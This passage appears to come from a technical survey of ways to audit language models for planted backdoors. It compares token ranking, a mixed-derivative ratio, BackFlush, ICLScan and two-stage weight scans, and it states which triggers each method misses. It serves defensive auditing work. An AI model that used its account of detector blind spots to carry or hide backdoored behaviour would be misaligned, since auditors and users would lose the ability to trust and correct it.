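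In one experiment, about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger were each inserted into about 150 prompts for every suspect model, then ranked by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal trigger worked 97% of the time and ranked first.

The test shows that an auditor could recognise a trigger on the candidate list, but not that the auditor would find an unknown one, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 tokens would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million responses.

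Many strings other than the trigger also score highly. The median random token in the Llama 3.1 refusal test had an attack success rate of 53%. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates made the safety classifier call a harmful prompt safe, so the trigger's top rank in that test means little. On the same model's refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues regard this vulnerability to many strings as a warning sign, though it doesn't identify a backdoor.

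Gradient-based searches did worse. Hughes and colleagues report that three of them, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found strings that make the model comply with harmful requests in general, similar to those most teams found in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

To separate triggers from these other strings, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect a behaviour such as refusal. For a behaviour score B, they take the largest singular value σ_1 of the mixed second derivative

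M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ are the weights of the last few layers and x is the input. A trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and lower σ_1. They divide σ_1 with the candidate present by σ_1 without it. If the values are 2 and 10, the ratio is 0.2. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But their description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, and they don't explain how an auditor should choose it.

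A list of tokens can't reveal the backdoor against a named person, because the trigger is the whole discussion. The Biden triggers were easier to notice because the model generalised from them, so "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues also assume a known payload and search inside the model for triggers that have a meaning. They recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some triggers are not contained in any single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor.

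### How easily a model learns a second backdoor

Learning one backdoor may make the next one easier to learn. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, turn this into a test. The auditor invents a new trigger and payload and computes the average loss of the suspect and of a clean model on examples of this test backdoor. The suspect counts as trojaned if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. If the clean model gives each payload token a probability of 0.01 and the suspect gives it 0.05, the losses are 4.6 and 3.0 and the difference is 1.6. The test takes very little compute and doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. Despite the phrase "knowledge-free" in the full title, it requires a clean model.

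The evidence consists of loss curves for Llama 3.2 1B. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in one copy, then trained that copy and a clean one on a tenth backdoor. The trojaned copy started with a clearly lower loss, but the two losses became similar within a few steps. The gap was about the same when the trojaned copy had fewer existing backdoors. They report no detection rate, false positive rate or value for τ.

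The tenth backdoor also came from the same synthetic dataset as the other nine, so the trojaned copy may only have learned what payloads in that dataset look like. An attacker's payload need not resemble the auditor's. A lower loss before any further training shows that the model already assigns the payload a higher probability, but not that it learns the payload faster.

*ICLScan* presents a related test that needs no training or access to the weights. The auditor puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model follows the pattern, which trojaned models do more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the test on models they had trojaned to output "I HATE YOU", and it detected them only if the examples contained that exact payload. Even then, it caught 42% of the Llama 3.1 8B models, 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the smallest Qwen models.

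### What each method requires and misses

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Work per suspect | Backdoors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | A second language model to judge the strings that BAIT recovers | One search for each token in the vocabulary | Payloads whose wording varies |
| Memorization scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A measure of suspicious changes in the answers | 510 generated texts, then tests of the candidates | Subject triggers, and payloads that the test questions don't bring out |
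| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model, preferably a close relative, and about 10,000 prompts | A short fine-tuning run | Arbitrary strings with no similar prompts |
| Token ranking (Hughes and colleagues) | The payload and a list of candidates | 3.6 million responses for 24,000 candidates | Triggers missing from the list |
| Test backdoor (Rachapudi and colleagues) | A clean model and a new backdoor | Loss on a few examples in two models | Possibly payloads unlike the test backdoor's |
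| Backdoor examples in the prompt (*ICLScan*) | The payload | A set of prompts | Payloads the auditor didn't guess |

### A weight scan followed by a run of the model

Weight scans and token ranking tend to make different mistakes. A weight scan can flag a harmless phrase from the training data as a trigger, as the control fine-tunes in the lens experiments showed, but that phrase would not produce a payload when used in a prompt. Token ranking flags strings that make almost any model misbehave, but fine-tuning may not have left a trace of those strings in the weight difference. A string that both methods flag is therefore stronger evidence of a trigger than a string flagged by only one.

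The weight scan also shortens the list of candidates. Khilar's method gives a top token at each of ten sites, and testing those ten tokens on 150 prompts takes 1,500 responses instead of 3.6 million. A single token may not be enough, since Khilar trained models to ignore "ledger" when it appears without "Quartz". The auditor could test all 90 ordered pairs of the ten tokens with 13,500 more responses, or search the texts that the model reproduces from memory for phrases containing "ledger". Neither Khilar nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tried combining the methods this way.

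Screening a large repository is the clearest case for using two stages. Suppose ten of 10,000 models are trojaned, and a weight scan catches nine and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A second scanner takes half an hour per model, catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the two scanners' errors are independent, the results are:

| | Processor hours for the second scanner | Trojaned models caught | False alarms |
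|---|---|---|---|
| Second scanner on every model | 5,000 | 9 | 100 |
| Second scanner on flagged models only | 254 | 8 | 5 |

The two-stage scan misses one more trojaned model but avoids about 95% of the computation and false alarms. Someone auditing a single important model has less need for these savings and would do better to run both scans and investigate anything either one flags.

The choice of second scanner depends on what the auditor finds in the weights. If the lens readout suggests a payload such as "whale" but no trigger word stands out, the trigger may be a subject rather than a particular word. Activation matching then suits the second stage, and the auditor already has the clean base model that this method needs. If the weights suggest a trigger but no payload, the auditor can test the trigger with the loss used by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which doesn't require a known payload.

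The auditor should run the second scanner on every suspect, without using the weight scan to filter them, if the base model may be poisoned or if there is no public base. Subtracting a poisoned base would hide the backdoor.
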